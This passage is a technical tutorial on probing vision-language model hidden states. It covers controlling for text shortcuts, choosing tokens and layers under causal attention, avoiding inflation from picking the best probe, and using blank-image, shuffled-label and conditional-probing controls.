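An interval that contains 0.5 does not rule out a text shortcut. With 100 independent test examples and balanced labels, the 95% interval for accuracy extends about 10 points on either side, so a shortcut worth 8 points could go unnoticed. With 1,000 examples, it extends about 3 points. An interval entirely above 0.5 means that the text predicts the label and the set needs repair, while one entirely below 0.5 usually means that the split has separated matched examples.

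In a fully crossed set with its quads intact, the text classifier's AUROC must be exactly 0.5, because each question appears with both labels and gets the same score each time. Any other value shows that examples are missing, duplicated or on the wrong side of the split. An image-only classifier should also score 0.5. In sets that are not crossed, the image-only classifier is the way to find editing artefacts.

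The check for balance has to come after the last filter, since removing bad images can undo the balance. Ben-Ami and colleagues dropped windows with blank or black frames, which left 1,196 of their 1,208 quads complete. Judging by their counts, the other 12 each kept one window with both questions, so each question in those quads appears with only one label. These 24 examples out of 4,808 are too few to matter in practice, but a filter that removed a tenth of the edited images would unbalance the set enough to matter.

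## Choosing which token and layer to read

Balancing a dataset stops the question from predicting the label. The choice of token can also help, because some hidden states in a VLM can't contain any information about the question.

### What causal attention rules out

Most VLMs use *causal attention*, in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) writes the rule as a mask that the model adds to its attention scores. For a token at position $i$ and another at position $j$,

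$$C_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \leq i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A causal mask gives later tokens a score of $-\infty$, which becomes an attention weight of zero. So if the image comes before the question, an image token's state at every layer depends only on the image and any text before it.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, tested whether the prompt affects image-token states in Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. When they swapped a prompt placed after the image, keeping the input the same length, the image-token states changed by exactly 0.0 at every layer. When the prompt came before the image, swapping it changed some image-token states in deep layers by up to 155.7.

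A probe can't recover the question from a state that is the same for every question. For the same reason, image tokens in this order can't be used to predict labels that depend on the question. They suit labels about the picture itself, such as whether the banana is yellow.

### When text reaches the image tokens

Many prompts open with a system message, which can affect the states of the image tokens that follow. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared image-token states in Qwen3-VL-8B with those for the image alone. With a system message before the image and the question after it, the average cosine similarity was 0.91. With the question also before the image, the average was 0.86, and similarity fell as low as 0.62 for the most affected tokens. A system message can predict the label only if it varies between items.

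Inputs with several images need more care. *RI-Prune* (2026) describes the usual order as system prompt, interleaved images and then the question. The second image's tokens receive information from the first image and any caption between them. Likewise, the tokens of an image in the second turn of a conversation receive information from the first turn's question.

Gemma 3 lets the tokens of an image attend to each other in both directions, but not to a question that comes after the image. If a model uses bidirectional attention over the whole prompt, information from the question can reach the image tokens wherever the question is placed. Repeating Zhang, Qiu and colleagues' swap test on the actual prompts will reveal any of these leaks.

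### Visual shortcuts that remain

A probe may not read the intended property even when the question is kept out of its input. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues studied benchmarks that label whether a request is safe given a picture. On VSCBench and MSSBench, probes on image tokens that could not have received the request still predicted the labels of unseen images with AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.899. Each of the 578 images in MSSBench appears with several requests but always has the same label, so the image alone determines the label.

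On three other benchmarks, a linear classifier given only coarse colour statistics reached AUROCs of 0.895, 0.989 and 1.000 without any VLM. A probe could do equally well by recognising the images' style. The banana's shape is a similar shortcut in the yellow-object data.

### Putting the question first

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, tested what information image tokens pick up from the text before them. Their synthetic images contained three objects, each covering a 4 × 4 block of image tokens. The prompt asked how many shapes had a certain attribute, whether any shape had it, or which shape was in a certain position, such as above the green square. The objects the question picked out were *referents*. For each task and layer, a linear probe classified each object as a referent or not, using only that object's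 image tokens.

With the task prompt, the probes' accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. Song and colleagues then trained new probes on the same images and labels under three control prompts. One was empty, one described the objects in the image, and one described three objects that weren't there. With these prompts, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer, so the image tokens must have taken in information from the task prompt.

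Song and colleagues conclude that the stated goal, not the mere mention of an object, causes the change, but their controls do not fully separate the two. None of the control prompts singles out the attribute in the original question, so no probe could have identified which objects were referents. A prompt that mentioned red without setting a task would be a better test.

The spatial task also has a possible shortcut. Exactly one object is above the green square, so it is usually the highest of the three, with the square in the middle. If the three heights are random and never equal, a probe could be right about 88% of the time without finding the square, by combining the word "above" with whether the object is in the upper half of the image. The other two tasks don't have this problem, since a red shape can be anywhere.

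The model uses the difference between referents and other objects. Song and colleagues averaged this difference and added it to, or subtracted it from, an object's tokens. This changed the answer as intended in about 60% of counting questions and nearly all other questions. A random vector of the same length did worse. They also found that asking the model to focus on colour strengthened the colour information in the image tokens. When the text comes before the image, a colour probe's score can therefore depend on the wording even if the image stays the same.

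Putting the question before the image can make the model less accurate. Abhinandan and colleagues measured this on NaturalBench, where a group of related image-question pairs counts as correct only if every answer is right. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 35.1% to 27.0%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 27.7% to 10.2%, while Gemma-3-27B's hardly changed. Stating the question both before and after the image restored Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 35.0% and left the image tokens' states the same as with the question first. This makes repeating the question a good option for studying how the question affects image tokens, although it only partly restored Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy.

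### How the position changes what a probe can read

With the image first, later tokens have access to progressively more of the prompt.

| Token | Information it can receive | What a probe might use instead of the intended property |
|---|---|---|
| Image token | image and any earlier text | visual style or the kind of object |
| Question token | image and the question so far | words in the question |
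| Option token | image, question and options so far | how plausible an option sounds |
| Final prompt token | the whole prompt | anything in the question or options |
| Response token | the whole prompt and the answer so far | wording of the answer |

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) mapped probe accuracy across positions in Qwen3-VL-8B. They used synthetic diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows, and asked about 11 properties such as the colour of node A. At the image tokens, probes could read node A's colour mainly around that node, and the readable area moved when the node was moved. Probes could read the number of arrows almost everywhere, including in the blank background. Accuracy at image tokens changed little from one language-model layer to the next.

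Among the question tokens, probe accuracy for most properties rose sharply at the words that named the node or edge. In "What color is node A?", the word "color" comes too early to carry information about which node matters. A probe on "color" could fail even though the right information is present in the model one or two tokens later. Counts, which don't depend on a particular node, were readable from the first text token.

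The tokens that cover an object are not always the best ones to read for information about it. In LLaVA-1.5, Yoshida and colleagues found higher accuracy when reading from the background than from the nodes. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that swapping whole strips of the image changed the model's answer about the left-to-right order of objects, but swapping only the tokens that covered the objects did not reliably change it.

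Yoshida and colleagues' first probes also relied on a visual shortcut. They scored 100% on some patches by reading the colour of whatever node was there, whether or not it was node A. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without the target and training the probes to label them as such.

The final prompt token is a common choice because it can draw on everything in the prompt, but it also exposes the probe to every shortcut in the text. It can also be a worse place to read labels that depend only on the image. On VSCBench and MSSBench, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained probes at this token with and without the request in the prompt, and tested them on unseen images. Including the request gave no improvement in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the changes in AUROC ranged from a loss of 0.095 to a gain of 0.017.

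Response tokens are even riskier to read. Suppose a model answers the yellow-object questions from the noun alone. Once it has written "yes" or "no", a probe on the next hidden state can read that word and score 80% on colour. *Mirage Probes* averages hidden states over the response, so its probes have access to the answer's wording. Reading the final prompt token avoids the written answer, but that token's hidden states in the last layers may already encode the word the model is about to produce.

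### Choosing a layer

The last layer is often a poor choice. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues built groups of four cases by pairing each of two scenes, one safe and one hazardous, with each of two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act in it. Only acting in the hazardous scene was unsafe. A rule that uses only the scene or only the request can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. A probe on the final prompt token in Qwen3-VL-8B ranked it first in 95.8% of groups at layer 11 and 83.1% at layer 35. For SmolVLM2-2.2B, the figure fell from 93.0% at layer 7 to 55.6% at layer 23.

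These results show that the middle layers carry information about both the scene and the request, but not that the model has combined the two. Even if it hasn't, a probe can rank the unsafe case first by adding a score for the scene to a score for the request.

### What layer 0 can and cannot control for

*Layer 0* is the input to the language model, before any of its layers have run. At a text position, it contains only that token's embedding, with nothing from the image or the rest of the question. A probe that succeeds there must be using the token's identity.

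At image positions, layer 0 contains the output of the image encoder and the bridge module. Ben-Ami and colleagues, for example, use it as a baseline for what raw image statistics can predict. It can be a demanding baseline, because the image encoder has already done much of the visual processing. In Yoshida and colleagues' experiment, accuracy at layer 0 was almost the same as at the encoder's last layer and changed little in later layers. A high score at layer 0 means the language model did not have to compute the property, not that the property is trivial.

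Layer 0 at the final prompt token is a much weaker control. This token is often a formatting marker that is the same in every prompt, so its layer-0 state is also the same and a probe on it has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. By the middle layers, the token's state contains information from the whole question. In the yellow-object data, a probe could score 50% at layer 0 and 80% at layer 20 entirely because information about the word "banana" had reached the final token.

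Zhang, Qiu and colleagues paired harmless and harmful requests about the same photographs, then replaced the photographs with a uniform grey picture. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B still reached an AUROC of 0.9645 at layer 11. At layer 0, a probe reading a final token shared by every prompt would have scored 0.5.

Averaging the layer-0 embeddings of all the question's tokens gives a better text control, since the average includes the noun. It still ignores word order, so unlike the deeper layers, it can't distinguish "Is the cube left of the sphere?" from "Is the sphere left of the cube?"

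### How picking the best probe inflates its score

Researchers often train a probe for every layer, position or attention head (one of several parallel units within a layer) and report the best one. Choosing it by test score also favors probes that scored well by chance. The table shows the expected highest accuracy when every probe guesses at random on a balanced yes/no label, assuming independent errors.

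| Probes compared | 200 test items | 2,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 50% |
| 36 layers | 57% | 52% |
| 36 layers at 10 positions | 60% | 53% |
| 32 heads in each of 36 layers | 62% | 54% |

Neighbouring layers and positions tend to make the same errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

Yoshida and colleagues' summary score has this problem. For each set of test diagrams, they took the highest accuracy over all positions, then averaged these maxima across sets. Averaging doesn't remove the inflation because each averaged number is already a maximum. For a yes/no property, each set has 200 diagrams. They counted any score above chance as a success, and edge properties in the image encoder scored close to chance. However, the probes could also answer that the target was missing, which was always wrong on the test diagrams. Uninformative positions may therefore have scored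 below chance, which would offset some of the inflation.

The inflation matters for their claim that the model contains information it fails to use. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 53.9% of questions about an arrow's direction and 55.9% of questions about whether a path linked two nodes, where guessing would give 50%. Their maps of individual question tokens are better evidence than the maxima. For paths, accuracy on these maps was only slightly above chance, but over a wide range of layers.

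*Nested cross-validation* prevents this inflation by choosing the layer and position without looking at the test items.

1. Divide the data into five outer folds, keeping matched examples together, and set one fold aside for testing.
2. Divide the other four folds into three inner folds. Train a probe for every layer, position and setting on two of them, score it on the third, and rotate until each inner fold has been the third.
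3. Choose the combination with the best inner score, retrain it on all four outer folds, and test it once on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat with each outer fold as the test set and combine the five results.

The chosen layer can differ between outer folds, so the final score describes the whole procedure, not one layer. A researcher can still plot accuracy at every layer to show where information appears, as long as the main result doesn't come from the highest point on the plot. The text baseline should go through the same search, because comparing the best of 36 layers with a baseline from a single layer would favour the probe even if neither had any information about the label.

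## Text-only, blank-image and shuffled-label controls for the probe

Even when the layer is chosen fairly, a probe's score may come from the question rather than the image. Running the model without its image tests the model's answers, but a probe is a separate classifier with its own labels, so it needs its own controls. Researchers can choose from seven controls, which change the probe's input, the model or the labels, and which fail in different ways.

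| Control | What changes | Probe | A score above chance means | A score at chance leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | the question's text replaces the hidden states | new classifier | the text predicts the label | a stronger text classifier might succeed |
| Image-free or blank-image states | the image is gone or blank | retrained | the text predicts the label through this model's states | the original probe may use an unintended visual feature |
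| The same states, original probe | the image is gone or blank | unchanged | the original probe can work from text | the inputs may just be unfamiliar |
| Text-only parent | the language model from which the VLM was built replaces the VLM | retrained | text processing without visual training is enough | the VLM may know text patterns that its parent does not |
| Mismatched images, original labels | each item gets another item's image | either | the text, or something the two images share, predicts the label | an odd pairing may disrupt the model's processing |
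| Randomly initialised model | random weights replace the learned ones | retrained | surface features such as word identity are enough | learned knowledge of language may predict the label |
| Shuffled labels | the labels | retrained | test examples have probably leaked into the training set | the text may predict the real labels |

"Chance" here means the score of the best constant answer, which is higher than random guessing if one label is more common.

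### Classifiers that receive only the text

The text classifier used to check a dataset before probing is also the simplest control for the probe. Using word counts, it scores 80% on the yellow-object data, the same as the noun lookup. The Naive Bayes baseline in *Mirage Probes*, which the next section examines, is one such control.

A text-only baseline built on word counts can't use word order. A fine-tuned language model can, but with a few hundred training examples it may do worse. Running both and comparing the probe with the better one is safest.

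Word counts also fail as a control when the test set contains new nouns. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on bananas and mugs to predict whether an object is yellow, then tests it on canaries. A bag-of-words classifier has learned no weight for "canary", so it can only guess. But in the VLM's hidden states, "canary" may lie close to "banana" because the model learned from text that both are yellow. The probe could then predict "yes" for canaries without using a picture and appear to beat the text baseline. With held-out nouns, the baseline needs features from a trained language model.

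### Retraining the probe without the image

The VLM itself can supply the features for a text-only or blank-image control. The researcher runs every question through the model without its image or with a blank one, extracts hidden states from the same token and layer as before, and trains a new probe on them with the original labels. These states still reflect the model's full language processing but contain no information about the original image.

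Without the images, all 100 banana questions in the yellow-object data produce the same hidden state. The new probe therefore gets only ten distinct inputs and can do no better than the noun lookup's 80%. If the probe on real images also scores 80%, that score is no evidence that the hidden states contain visual information. If it scores 90%, the extra 10 points probably come from the images.

Blank images should all be the same size. If each one keeps the dimensions of the photograph it replaces, the number of image tokens still varies and may correlate with the label, for instance if catalogue pictures of bananas have different proportions from holiday snapshots. A probe could then predict the label from input length, and the researcher would mistake this for a language prior.

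Using more than one image-free condition also helps. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* trained probes on hidden states from runs with no image, a white field, random noise and real photographs, and averaged the states of text tokens and image tokens separately. If probes from different image-free conditions disagree, their scores depend on the choice of blank input as well as on the text.

If the retrained probe scores at chance, then this type of probe does not predict the label from the text as this model represents it. The original probe may still not be reading the intended property, since a probe on image tokens could be using the banana's shape or the style of the photograph. A blank picture may also change how the model processes the question, for example by making it prepare to refuse, so that the text is harder to decode than it would be with a photograph. Song and colleagues ran the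 opposite control for image tokens, in which they kept the pictures, removed the task from the prompt and retrained the probes.

### Applying the original probe to blank images

A quicker test is to apply the trained probe, unchanged, to states from blank-image runs. If it still predicts the labels, it can do so from the text alone. If it fails, the reason is unclear, because the probe was not trained on states from blank images.

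Suppose a probe on the yellow-object data uses only the noun. With real photographs, it scores every banana or lemon question +1.5 and every mug or chair question −1.5, predicts "yes" for scores above zero, and is right 80% of the time. If a grey picture shifts all the hidden states in a direction that lowers the score by 3, the scores become −1.5 and −4.5, so the probe predicts "no" for every question and its accuracy falls to 50%.

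The probe never used the pictures, though a researcher might take this fall of 30 points as proof that it did. Retraining the probe on the grey-image states would adjust its constant and bring its score back to 80%, so the retrained probe gives the fairer estimate of what can be predicted from the text.

The original probe's AUROC would reveal the mistake in this case, because it stays at 0.80 after the shift. Lowering all scores equally does not change their order. But blank images may also shift the states for some questions more than others, and then the AUROC can fall too.

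The two versions answer different questions. The retrained probe measures how well the text *could* predict the label, while the original probe tests whether one particular classifier *does* rely on text. A study can use both, but only success on blank images is clear evidence from the original probe. (Researchers also use blank images in activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another, as in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026).)

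### Swapping images under the same question

Mismatched photographs avoid unfamiliar inputs. In the yellow-object data, a researcher can pair each banana question with a photograph of a different banana and keep the original label. The resulting states resemble those the probe was trained on.

Replacing the pictures while keeping the nouns and labels separates two probes that both score 80% on the original data. The probe that reads the noun still scores 80%, because neither the nouns nor the labels have changed. The probe that reads colour, if its errors are spread evenly, falls to 61%, because the new picture's colour matches the old label only 68% of the time and the probe's own errors reduce the agreement further (0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 ≈ 0.61).

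A probe that recognises a banana by its shape would also still score 80%, since the new photograph shows a banana too. Swapping photographs between different objects would reveal this reliance on shape, but it would also pair a question about a banana with a picture of a mug, and the model may process such a mismatch unusually.

If the researcher retrains the probe on mismatched images, the original and retrained probes can both learn to use the noun and score 80%. The retrained probe therefore gives another estimate of how well the text alone predicts the label, with ordinary photographs instead of blank images.

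### Comparing a VLM with its text-only parent

Many VLMs start from a language model whose weights are public. Probing that language model shows how much of a "visual" label can be decoded without any visual training.

In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL with Qwen2.5, and Pixtral with Mistral Nemo. Each input was a short Python program that draws up to eight rectangles and trapeziums. The program lists the edges by their coordinates, in random order, so the shapes are hard to work out from the text. The models are much better at counting the shapes from the finished drawing than from the code.

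The researchers generated 12,000 programs and gave only the code to both VLMs and text-only models. At six layers of each model, they averaged the hidden states over the input and trained linear probes to predict the number of rectangles and the number of trapeziums. The probes did better than chance, but those on the VLMs scored about the same as those on the text-only models. If the researchers had tested only the VLMs, they might have concluded that visual training had taught the models to picture the shapes.

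The same pattern appeared with a second type of probe, which had to match each program to its drawing among 256 candidates. DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, encoded the drawings as vectors. Linear maps from the models' hidden states for the code to these vectors worked about equally well for VLMs and their parent models.

Some of the accuracy may come from simple cues. Both shapes have four edges, so the number of drawing commands gives the total number of shapes. Under the sampling procedure, a classifier given only this total could identify the number of rectangles about 37% of the time, compared with 25% for always answering "one". These figures are not directly comparable with the published scores, which average over classes. The cue affects both models in a pair, so it does not undermine the comparison between them.

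Similar scores would mean little if the probes could not detect a difference. Singh and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce, from the code alone, the hidden states it forms when given the drawing. Probes on this model scored higher, which shows that the earlier scores had room to rise. The researchers caution that extra training on the same kind of program could also have raised the scores.

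The experiment measured what visual training adds to the representation of text. If a VLM given a picture scores higher than its parent language model, the gain could come from the picture or from changes in how the VLM processes words. Those changes can lower or raise the score. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Qwen2.5-VL without an image rated the concreteness of words with an error of 0.984, compared with 0.745 for the text-only Qwen2.5. A VLM may also have learned text patterns from visual question datasets that its parent was not trained on. The VLM's own image-free states are therefore the better text baseline, and comparison with the parent shows where the text information came from.

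### Randomly initialised models

A model with random weights still turns different words into different vectors. If a probe succeeds on that model's states, the label can be predicted from input features that survive without learning, such as which words the input contains or how long it is. Singh and colleagues retrained all their probes on a randomly initialised decoder, and the retrained probes scored well below those on trained models.

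That result rules out the simplest explanations, but not the language prior. In the canary example, nothing in a random model would place "canary" near "banana", so its probe would score at chance on the new noun. A probe on the trained model could still predict "yellow" from the word alone. A large gap between the trained and random models therefore shows that training made the label easier to decode, but not whether the model learned about language, vision or both.

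### Why a text-reading probe passes the shuffled-label control

Many researchers report only one control, in which they shuffle the labels among the examples and retrain the probe. If accuracy falls to chance, they conclude that the original probe found real information in the hidden states.

Suppose a researcher shuffles all 1,000 labels in the yellow-object data. About half of the banana images and about half of the mug images now have the label "yes". The noun no longer predicts the label, so a probe that reads only the noun falls from 80% to 50%. It passes the control by 30 points although it never uses the images. Shuffling breaks the label's link to both the image and the question, so the researcher cannot tell from the drop in accuracy which of them the probe was using.

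A probe's *selectivity* is its score on real labels minus its score on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the usual interpretation of high selectivity, that the representation encodes the property. For the noun probe, this is true only in the sense that the representation encodes the noun and the noun predicts colour.

Shuffling labels is also a weak test of memorisation when the researcher scores the probe on new examples. Random training labels carry no information about the test set, so even a probe that memorised every training example should score at chance. The researcher has to check accuracy on the *training* examples to see how much a probe can memorise. A linear probe with several thousand weights can often fit random labels on a few hundred examples perfectly. On test examples, the control mainly catches errors such as test items that slipped into the training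 set.

### Shuffled labels in published studies

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the outputs of the image encoder, the bridge module (the "projection") and the language model (the "response") in several VLMs. The table shows probe accuracy for LLaVA-NEXT with real labels before the slash and shuffled labels after it.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder | Projection | Response |
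|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kinds of object | 6.7% | 97.3 / 10.4 | 96.6 / 10.6 | 94.1 / 15.5 |
| 15 dog breeds | 6.7% | 90.4 / 4.7 | 87.2 / 6.1 | 37.5 / 4.9 |
| Four spatial relations | 25% | 49.8 / 25.4 | 49.8 / 23.6 | 37.6 / 22.5 |
| Counts from 1 to 4 | 25% | 94.4 / 23.8 | 95.7 / 25.7 | 81.2 / 9.0 |

Chandhok and colleagues take the low scores with shuffled labels as support for their probes. A language prior cannot affect the probes at the encoder and the projection, because the question has not yet entered the model there, but it could affect the probe at the response. In the recognition tasks the question is the same for every picture, but for counts and spatial relations it names the objects, as in "How many dogs are there in the image?" Shuffling the labels cannot show whether those names predict the answer.

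Two other parts of the study address this better. The counting and spatial images come from PaintSkills, a synthetic dataset that places objects uniformly. The researchers also gave the questions to Vicuna, a text-only model, which scored 25.6% on spatial relations. But Vicuna wasn't trained on these labels, and the table of its results doesn't include counting. A text classifier trained on the probe's examples would show whether text alone can predict the labels for counting and spatial relations.

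A more likely shortcut for the response probe is reading the model's written answer, since the probe averages the states of the output tokens, which include that answer. On objects, spatial relations and counts, the probe and LLaVA-NEXT's written answers have the same accuracy to one decimal place, as one would expect if the probe reads the answer. Such a probe would also pass the shuffled-label control.

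The 9.0% score for counting is far below chance. With 2,160 test scenes divided evenly between four counts, random labels should give a score within about two points of 25%. The gap suggests a fault in the procedure, such as different label frequencies in the training and test sets. The 15.5% for objects is above chance, which could just mean that some objects are more common than others.

Unequal label frequencies can also inflate selectivity. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and probed the state from which each model produces its answer. The probes scored between 48.7% and 69.1% at predicting the correct option letter for 191 questions. The control assigned each question a random letter, with all four equally likely. Selectivity was above 25 points for every version.

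With the real labels, A is correct for 71 questions and D for only 23, so always answering A scores 37%. The weakest probe beats that baseline by less than 12 points. Zhang, Fang and Liang also probed the average state of the question tokens and got between 43.9% and 62.2%, which is 3 to 15 points below the result for the answer state of the same version. The question tokens may contain information from the image as well as the text, so it is unclear how much of the score depends on the image. Retraining the probes on blank-image states would answer that.

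### Control tasks and what they measure

The shuffled-label control is a simplified form of the *control task* in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). The paper compares each real task with a control task to test whether probes on language models find grammatical information or just learn the task from their training data.

1. Take a task such as labelling every word with one of 45 parts of speech.
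2. Assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, drawn so that common tags stay common.
3. Give every occurrence of a word its assigned tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.

When the control task assigns each word a random tag, memorisation helps on test data because the same words occur again. A probe can do well by recognising each word and recalling its tag, without any knowledge of grammar. On hidden states from the language model ELMo, two probes with nearly the same accuracy on the real task differed greatly on the control task.

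| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher on the real task but could memorise much more. Reducing it to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy and made it more selective. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by disabling random units during training, did not consistently help.

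A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first-layer probe may be more accurate because each word's identity is easier to read from that layer.

For a VLM, the equivalent is to give each question or noun a fixed random label. In the yellow-object data, all bananas might become "no" and all mugs "yes". A linear probe that can separate the ten nouns would then score 100%, 20 points more than the noun probe gets on the real labels. This would show that the nouns are easy to read from that hidden state, which an example-by-example shuffle, scoring 50%, would not reveal. It would not measure how much of the real score comes from text.

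Later work disputes whether a high control score reflects the probe's own capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompt instead of an ordinary classifier and reached 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real tags. By that gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the study, although another test in the paper had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that representations cannot encode random labels. The word determines the label, and the representation encodes the word, so the probe's success need not come from its own capacity.

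*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the ideal control probe only memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the control with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe, which penalises probes that are complex or need a lot of data. None of these proposals separates the contribution of the text from that of the image. A noun that predicts colour well would also reduce the number of bits needed to transmit the labels.

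An early study of vision and language shows that a control task and a text baseline can support different conclusions. In *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations*, Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to map a word's representation in a caption to the visual features of the object in the photograph. They tested it on kinds of object that were absent from its training data. With BERT, a text-only language model, the best-matching image patch showed the right kind of object 88.1% of the time. As a control, they retrained the probe with each kind of object paired with pictures of another kind, for example all cats with dogs, and it scored 3.0%.

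The probe was highly selective. But GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context, reached 87.3%, so nearly all of BERT's success required only the identity of the noun. Context did help find the *exact* patch that belonged to the caption, where BERT scored 12.0% and GloVe 5.1%. When the researchers hid the rest of the caption, BERT fell slightly below GloVe.

The control score also depended on the split. On object categories that occurred in training, the probe with mismatched pairs reached 41.3% because it could learn the mismatches, such as "cat" paired with images of dogs.

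### Shuffling within each question

Shuffling labels is a useful test of visual information when the researcher shuffles them separately among the images that share the same question, instead of all together.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method to control for a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from the chain into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher AUROC with real labels than with shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The researchers also ran an "origin control",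 which gives each position one random label, similar to Hewitt and Liang's control task.

In the yellow-object data, shuffling the labels within each noun keeps 80 "yes" labels among the bananas and 20 among the mugs but assigns them to random pictures. The table shows the best test accuracy for two kinds of hidden state.

| The state contains | Real labels | All labels shuffled | Shuffled within each noun |
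|---|---|---|---|
| The noun only | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| The noun and the colour | 100% | 50% | 80% |

The probe beats the ordinary control by 30 points on the state that contains only the noun and by 50 points on the other state. When the labels are shuffled within nouns, the first margin falls to zero and the second to 20 points. For a given question, shuffling the labels has the same effect as shuffling the pictures, so this control is equivalent to using mismatched images with the same question, and it needs no new runs of the model.

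Repeating the shuffle also gives a significance test. If the states contain nothing about the label beyond the question, the real labels are one more random arrangement, and the probe's score on them should fall among its scores on the shuffled labels. The probability of scoring higher on the real labels than on all of 999 shuffles by chance is then one in a thousand.

The method requires several images per question, with both labels among them. If each question occurs only once, the shuffle changes nothing, so the probe and the control get the same score. A researcher can instead group questions for which a text classifier predicts similar probabilities and shuffle labels within each group, but the quality of this control is limited by the quality of the classifier.

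### Measuring what the hidden states add

The simplest way to compare a probe with a text baseline is to subtract the baseline's score from the probe's. If the probe gets 85% and the text classifier gets 80%, the states appear to add 5 points. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this subtraction can fail badly when the probe and the baseline capture different information.

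Suppose a hidden state contains a noisy reading of the colour, right 75% of the time, and nothing about the noun. Subtracting the 80% baseline gives 75 − 80 = −5 points, even though the reading contains information that the noun does not and can help identify the green bananas.

*Conditional probing* gives the second classifier both sources. Let $T$ be the text features and $H$ the hidden state. The quantity of interest is the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that the hidden state removes once the text is known:

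$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid T) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid T, H)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \cdot)$ is the lowest average of $-\log_2 p(Y)$ that any classifier in a chosen family $\mathcal V$, such as logistic regression, can reach with the given inputs. The researcher estimates it in four steps.

1. Train a classifier from the family on the text features alone. (Hewitt and colleagues fill the place of the hidden state with zeros, so that both classifiers have inputs of the same size.)
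2. Train another on the text features joined to the hidden state.
3. For each, average $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct label on test examples.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

In the yellow-object data, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the noun reduces this to 0.72 bits. A classifier given both the noun and the noisy colour reading reduces it to 0.60 bits, so the hidden state adds 0.12 bits of information beyond the noun.

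| Measure | Noun | Colour reading | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Uncertainty left | 0.72 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.60 bits |

Accuracy doesn't improve when the classifier has both the text and the reading. If the reading indicates that a banana is not yellow, the probability of "yellow" falls from 80% to 57%, so the best answer is still "yes". Conditional probing uses bits because they measure this change in probability even when the answer stays the same. For the same reason, AUROC is a better second measure than accuracy.

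Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo, with the model's context-free word vectors as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline score gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent loss was information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a larger model, part-of-speech information beyond what the word itself provides lasted much deeper into the network than subtraction had suggested.

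The choice of $\mathcal V$ matters because the method measures only the information that classifiers in that family can use. If the family were unrestricted, a hidden state could never provide more information about the label than the raw image and question from which the model computed it. Restricting $\mathcal V$ to linear classifiers lets the method measure what information the model has made easy for a linear classifier to extract.

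The text features $T$ have to be strong. If $T$ is a bag of words, the hidden state $H$ can appear to add visual information when it only supplies word order or general knowledge. A better choice for $T$ is the VLM's own hidden state for the same question with a blank image, taken at the same token and layer. A researcher who prefers simpler features can test them by replacing $H$ with this blank-image state. Any gain over $T$ then comes from textual information that the features missed.

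An overconfident probe can make a hidden state's real contribution appear to be zero or negative. In *Cosine Misleads*, the probe for one version had an accuracy of 66.0%, but it was too certain when it was wrong. Its average loss was 1.307 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), slightly worse than the 1.267 it would get by ignoring the hidden state and giving each answer letter a probability equal to how often it is correct. Stronger regularisation or calibrating the probabilities separately reduces this problem.

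### When text and image carry the same information

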